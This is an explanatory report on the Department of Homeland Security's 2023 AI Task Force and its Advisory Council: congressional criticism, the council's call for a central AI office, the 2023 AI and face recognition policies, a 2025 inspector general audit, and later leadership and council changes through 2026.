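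Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, welcomed the task force on the day Mayorkas announced it. In the committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Statement on DHS Establishment of AI Task Force* (2023), she called it "a positive step forward" that would reduce the risks of AI while using it for security. She noted that her committee had already advanced bills to use AI against human trafficking, the opioid epidemic and cyber threats, goals that overlapped considerably with the task force's. In her short statement, she did not ask how DHS would carry out the work.

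Nancy Mace, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and information technology, was more critical. In a letter to Mayorkas on 15 May, published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), she said the subcommittee applauded the task force's goal and wanted it to succeed, but she objected to an "apparent lack of attention" to border security. She wrote that the memo did not contain the terms "illegal immigration", "irregular migration", "border patrol agents" or "border security", and asked Mayorkas to direct the task force to focus on the southern border as well.

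Two of the four tasks were about helping customs officers look for fentanyl and inspect cargo at the border, so the complaint about border security was too broad if taken literally.

However, Mace had a point about migration. None of the four tasks dealt with people who cross between the official ports of entry. Mayorkas had talked that spring about using AI to help border patrol agents, but he did not make that one of the tasks.

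To support her case, she wrote that more than 2.76 million illegal immigrants had crossed the south-western border in fiscal 2022, but the NBC News headline she cited refers to 2.76 million crossings, and one person can cross several times. Mayorkas had pointed out that migrants expelled under the pandemic rules got no enforcement record and no ban on trying again, according to NewsNation's *Mayorkas says AI, China top threats to national security*.

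Despite the gap in the memo, the Border Patrol was using AI. By September 2023 it had more than 200 mobile surveillance towers along the south-western border, according to Hysen's written testimony. Software on the towers picks out possible threats in the camera images and passes them to agents, who decide what to do. Mayorkas may have seen less need for a task force in an area where a component was already well advanced, though he does not seem to have said so.

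Mace wanted to go further than towers. She suggested in a Fox News interview that AI could improve agents' monitoring and help collect biometrics, such as fingerprints or face images, from everyone who crosses the border, especially those who cross illegally by land. That would have raised harder questions for the Responsible Use Group than cargo scanning did. It would also have divided her own party. At the September hearing, Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican and former police officer, said he was strongly against the government using AI to enforce laws and regulations. Hysen assured him that officers would still make the decisions.

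Mace's other objection was that the task force would "further complicate" an already fragmented federal approach to AI. She wanted a single approach that would complement NIST's framework for managing AI risks. The "disjointed directives" she listed were fairly weak evidence of a conflict with the task force, because none of them covered how DHS should use AI for work such as searching lorries. The White House's Blueprint was a statement of principles, the Commerce Department was still gathering comments, and the China order concerned investment.

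Mace had better evidence of fragmentation by September, when she told the hearing that the White House budget office was more than two years late with guidance for agencies on buying and using AI. Until it arrived, each department had to work out its own rules. But Congress had also contributed by ordering DHS to write a separate AI policy. The order came in the Advancing American AI Act, passed five months before Mace's letter.

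She had asked for a staff briefing on both concerns by 25 May. Neither side appears to have published a written reply or an account of a briefing. The closest thing to a public answer is Hysen's testimony to her subcommittee on 14 September. He wrote that AI would "continue to transform our border security mission", and that DHS was moving "in lockstep with the rest of the Executive Branch" and working to adopt the NIST framework.

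That addressed both objections in general terms, but Hysen did not mention the letter or say that the task force had taken on any work on migration. Mace did not press him. A House vote was about to start, and she spent her five minutes questioning Arati Prabhakar, the President's science adviser. Her only specific criticism of DHS that day was that it had left an important facial recognition programme out of its public inventory.

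## What was the Advisory Council asked to do, and what came of both efforts?

In March 2023, before he created the task force, Mayorkas asked the Advisory Council for advice on how DHS should use AI. The council was due to meet and vote on that advice on the afternoon of 14 September, while Hysen was testifying to Mace's subcommittee. It recommended a central AI office. Also on 14 September, DHS published two policies that it credited to the task force and named Hysen its first Chief AI Officer. The council still exists, with new members, but the last clear evidence of the task force dates from January 2025.

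### The March tasking

Mayorkas sent the council his request on 27 March 2023, a day before his Senate testimony and before he signed the task force memo on 20 April. He asked for six subcommittees, according to the notice DHS published in early April. One would review the department's security grants and another its alternatives to detention, programmes for supervising migrants without locking them up. Two would study its workplaces and its employees' skills.

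The other two subcommittees would help develop the department's AI strategy. The AI Mission Focused Subcommittee would consider how DHS could best use AI in its work, and the AI Threats and Defense Subcommittee would consider how to build defences against AI used by an adversary.

Mayorkas therefore gave equal weight to using AI and defending against it in March, but concentrated on using it in April. He may have been leaving defence to the outside advisers, at least at first.

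The council could only make recommendations. Security Magazine reported that the task force would review the council's findings and carry them out "where appropriate". Outsiders would supply ideas, and officials who knew the department's systems and budgets would decide which to use. The weakness was that the chairs would be judging advice about their own work, and published accounts of the memo mention no requirement to explain why a recommendation was rejected.

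The timetable also limited the council's influence, because its members were to vote on their findings in mid to late summer, after the task force's concept of operations was due.

### A central AI office

The council met on 14 September at the department's St Elizabeths campus in Washington, with the public listening by phone. In its meeting notice, DHS listed four draft reports for a vote, including the one on AI missions. The council approved the AI report and two others, but not the report on alternatives to detention, according to Bennet (2023) in *DHS Advisory Council Approves Recommendations on AI Use, Workforce Development, Grant Program*.

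DHS's 21-page *HSAC Artificial Intelligence Mission Focused Subcommittee Final Report* (2023) starts from the department's 2020 strategy and says that AI could improve transport security, speed up the processing of migrants, strengthen supply chains and intercept contraband. The task force was already working on supply chains and contraband, but not on migrant processing. The subcommittee's interest there was in faster paperwork, which is different from the border enforcement that Mace had asked for.

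Its main recommendation was a central AI office that could enforce policy and draw on the department's data systems, including its "data lakes", which are large stores of raw data from many sources. This addressed two weaknesses of the task force, that it had a one-year term and that its chairs lacked authority over the components. A permanent office with enforcement powers could have told Customs and Border Protection to retest a model or stop using it. It might also have persuaded components to share the data that new models need.

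Potomac Officers Club's *DHS Council Subcommittees Recommend Workforce, AI Process Improvements* (2023) describes the proposed office differently, as one that would promote the use of AI inside the department. One office could both promote AI and enforce the rules on it, but officials whose success depends on getting AI into use have a reason to enforce them leniently.

The council amended the report to keep humans involved in AI decision-making. At the House hearing that afternoon, Hysen similarly described AI as "decision support" for officers. His commitment, as reported, was stronger because he said that officers were responsible for the decisions, whereas a person can be involved in a decision without having much influence on it. An officer at San Ysidro, for example, may find it hard to disagree with a computer's warning in the short time available.

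DHS does not appear to have published a response to the recommendation. Mayorkas said that the council's impact could be felt in the department's "ongoing work to leverage the power of AI", but this was more a compliment to the council than a decision on its recommendation. Hysen's appointment as Chief AI Officer looks like a partial response, but Mayorkas appointed him before the council met. Mayorkas could have seen a draft of the report before making the appointment.

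### The restricted report on threats

The AI Threats and Defense Subcommittee, which had to assess how adversaries could use AI and recommend research and defences in response, also produced a draft. According to DHS's *Meeting; Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2023), the council was to meet online for an hour on 29 August to hear a briefing on the draft, discuss it and vote. DHS closed the meeting to the public because the draft contained sensitive law enforcement information and disclosure could "significantly frustrate" the proposed actions.

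The subcommittee therefore produced at least a draft report, but DHS does not seem to have published it or the result of the vote. The report was not on the agenda for 14 September, which could mean that the council had approved it in August or that the members had sent it back for more work.

There are good reasons to restrict a document like this, since a careful list of ways to attack the United States with AI would help an attacker, but outsiders then cannot tell whether the task force took the advice. At the September hearing, Nick Langworthy, a New York Republican, asked what DHS was doing about increasingly powerful cyberattacks by America's adversaries. Hysen pointed to the task force and its work with CISA on protecting infrastructure. He did not mention the report, which the council had been due to vote on 16 days earlier.

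### The policies of August and September 2023

On 14 September, DHS announced two policies that it said the task force had developed. Mayorkas had signed one of them, Policy Statement 139-06, in August. It covers how the department's components acquire and use AI, and *Testimony of Eric Hysen* (2023) calls it the "foundational policy on responsible AI use".

He also wrote that the annual defence authorisation act had required the policy. Congress had ordered it in the Advancing American AI Act, with a deadline of 21 June, so Mayorkas signed it at least 41 days late. DHS would have had to write the policy even without the task force. The task force may still have made it better or quicker to write, but DHS did not say what the group contributed. Credit is harder to assign because Hysen both chaired the task force and was the department's head of information technology, whom the law required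 to help draft the policy.

DHS summarised the policy statement in three principles:

- AI systems must meet the requirements of President Trump's 2020 executive order.
- DHS will acquire and use AI only in ways that are consistent with the Constitution and other applicable law.
- DHS will not base AI-supported decisions, or its handling of the data behind them, on the "inappropriate consideration" of characteristics such as race, religion, age, disability or nationality.

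The first two restated duties that DHS already had. The third was more specific, although its scope depends on the word "inappropriate". DHS could hardly have left that word out, because immigration law itself treats people differently according to their nationality, and an outright ban would have stopped officers from applying the law. But the word leaves a lot of room for argument about, for example, a model that gives extra weight to a traveller's country of birth.

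The policy statement also left much of the practical work to the DHS components. According to CISA's *Partner AI Publications*, it directed all of them to establish their own policies and practices for acquiring and using AI.

The other policy, Directive 026-11, covers face recognition and is much more concrete. DHS must test every use of the technology for unintended bias, review its existing systems, and test them again periodically. Officials cannot use a face match as the only basis for a law enforcement or civil enforcement action. The privacy office, the civil rights office and the chief information officer's office review all new uses.

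The directive also gives American citizens a right to opt out of face recognition for specific purposes outside law enforcement. According to the department's summary, that right does not extend to foreign visitors or migrants, who make up a large share of the people DHS deals with. The rule on enforcement is also limited, because an officer can still rely on a face match together with other evidence, even if the match first drew attention to the person.

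Even so, the face recognition directive is better evidence of the task force's influence than the policy statement. Hysen cited a statutory requirement for the policy statement but not for the directive, which he presented as one of several more specific policies that would follow the statement. The directive also turned part of Mayorkas's April promise, that DHS would rigorously test its AI for bias, into a written rule for one of the department's most contentious technologies.

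Near the start of his written testimony, Hysen repeated the promise that AI would be "clearly explainable to the people we serve". Later in the same document, and again when he spoke, he promised explainable AI only "to the extent possible", which was probably more honest.

### Generative AI pilots and the components' own projects

In his testimony, Hysen identified one set of AI tools as part of the task force's work. DHS would test generative AI that could help employees understand department policies, research complex topics and write first drafts of routine documents. He said the work would proceed in phases, and that his office would watch it closely while the department's oversight offices advised. DHS was also preparing guidance and training for staff who wanted to use commercial products with publicly available information.

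These were cautious choices, because a chatbot that misreads a travel policy does far less harm than one that misreads an asylum claim could. They also had little to do with the four tasks Mayorkas had set in April, none of which was about office work. The task force seems to have widened its remit, as Mayorkas had suggested it might when he talked about taking advice on its scope.

Much of the other AI in the testimony came from the components:

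- The Transportation Security Administration and Delta Air Lines had begun to offer a service that let passengers who opted in check a bag, pass through security and board using only a photograph.
- Immigration and Customs Enforcement's investigators had a system for finding criminal patterns in large amounts of data, including the contents of phones searched under court order.
- The Coast Guard was working with the Defense Department on software to spot small objects at sea during search and rescue.
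- The Secret Service was assessing whether AI could pick out suspicious activity in complex data.

Hysen did not credit the task force with any of these projects, or with the San Ysidro seizure and Operation Renewed Hope, though both fell within its tasks. Because of this overlap, the task force could easily be given credit for results that the components would have achieved anyway. To show that it had made a difference in these areas, DHS would have needed to give an example of something a component could not have done without it, and Hysen gave none.

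In January 2025, DHS published a playbook for public bodies that recorded the results of several generative AI pilots, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds*. The department had launched DHSChat, an internal chatbot for drafting reports and summarising information, in December 2024. Nextgov's *Homeland Security CTO announces departure*, a 2025 report, credits David Larrimore, the department's chief technology officer, with leading its development. It is hard to separate the task force's work from the technology office's by that stage.

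### Hysen's three jobs

When Mayorkas made Hysen Chief AI Officer, Hysen kept his post as chief information officer and remained co-chair of the task force. His new duties were to promote AI innovation and safety across DHS and to advise the Secretary and other leaders.

Combining the jobs had practical advantages. As chief information officer, Hysen already had legal powers over the department's technology that a new AI officer would have lacked, and he could connect the task force's temporary projects to a permanent office. But the announcement gave the Chief AI Officer no new enforcement power, so it fell short of what the council recommended that day. It also made one person responsible for both encouraging the use of AI and keeping it safe.

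### The inspector general's audit

The department's inspector general later examined how well all this was working. The audit, dated 30 January 2025, contains 20 recommendations, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association's notice *DHS OIG Publishes Report on DHS's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). DHS agreed with all of them.

The auditors credited the department with appointing a Chief AI Officer, setting up the task force and other groups, and issuing policies specific to AI. Their main criticism was that the 2020 strategy had no implementation plan. Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts* adds that the task force had yet to finish important updates to that strategy. This failure is telling because Mayorkas had asked the Advisory Council to help with the strategy 22 months earlier. The council delivered at least one report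 in under six months, but the department had still not finished its part of the work.

The auditors also found problems with oversight. DHS had reported 13 uses of AI at least a year late. The privacy office's rules did not make clear when an AI system that might affect people's rights needed a compliance review, and the office did not track the required reviews effectively. The auditors also wanted the components to follow the department's process for identifying, assessing and tracking their uses of AI. DHS had recognised the need for a basic step like this in 2020.

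The inspector general was concerned that DHS had weak means of finding out whether its AI systems harmed people or treated groups unfairly. The findings do not show that any particular system did. This weakness undercuts the 2023 policies more than a single bad result would have, since testing and review were supposed to be their main protection. Biometric Update also judged the review process for face recognition inadequate, despite the directive.

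### After January 2025

The audit appeared ten days after President Trump returned to office. He had already rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, and Mayorkas was no longer Secretary. Hysen also left DHS that month. Larrimore took over as Chief AI Officer while remaining chief technology officer, and led a combined team of about 150 employees and contractors, which was closer, at least in size, to the central office the council had wanted. Larrimore left on 25 April 2025. That month, the department was looking to cut the AI Corps, according to a Federal News Network report cited by Nextgov. Larrimore had helped create the corps, a group of specialists with an initial hiring target of 50.

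The council had asked for an office able to enforce the rules on AI. The post of Chief AI Officer has survived and become more powerful, but not in that way. According to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), DHS updated its AI directive in October 2026 to let the Chief AI Officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including those that prohibit particular uses of AI. Experts expressed alarm at the change.

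The task force's fate is less clear. Its original one-year term ended in April 2024, but the department's fiscal 2025 budget named it, and the inspector general's auditors still treated it as active in January 2025, so Mayorkas or his staff must have extended it, formally or otherwise. DHS does not appear to have announced either closing the task force or continuing it under the Trump administration. It may simply have stopped meeting, since Mayorkas and Hysen have both left and a permanent official now oversees the AI work.

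The Advisory Council continues. Kristi Noem, Mayorkas's successor, renewed its charter in March 2025, cut its maximum membership from 40 to 35 and replaced the co-chairs with a chair and vice chair, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Secretary renews Homeland Security Advisory Council*. Edwards (2025) reported in *DHS Unveils New Homeland Security Advisory Council Members* that Trump and Noem appointed 22 new members in June 2025. They included the broadcaster Mark Levin, the former New York mayor Rudy Giuliani and Trump's former campaign manager Corey Lewandowski, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces appointments to the Homeland Security Advisory Council*. Mayorkas had also dismissed the members he inherited and brought in his own.

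Noem's council was due to meet on 10 December 2025, mostly in closed session, to discuss new assignments and sensitive operations, according to DHS's *Notice of Partially Closed Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). The department did not name the assignments in its summary of the notice, so it is unclear whether AI was among them. In September 2026 Markwayne Mullin, by then Secretary, added three members, citing their experience in law enforcement, national security and business. In *DHS Secretary Mullin Appoints Three New Members to Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2026), the department still promises "independent advice", but describes the members as "all dedicated to implementing President Trump's objectives".
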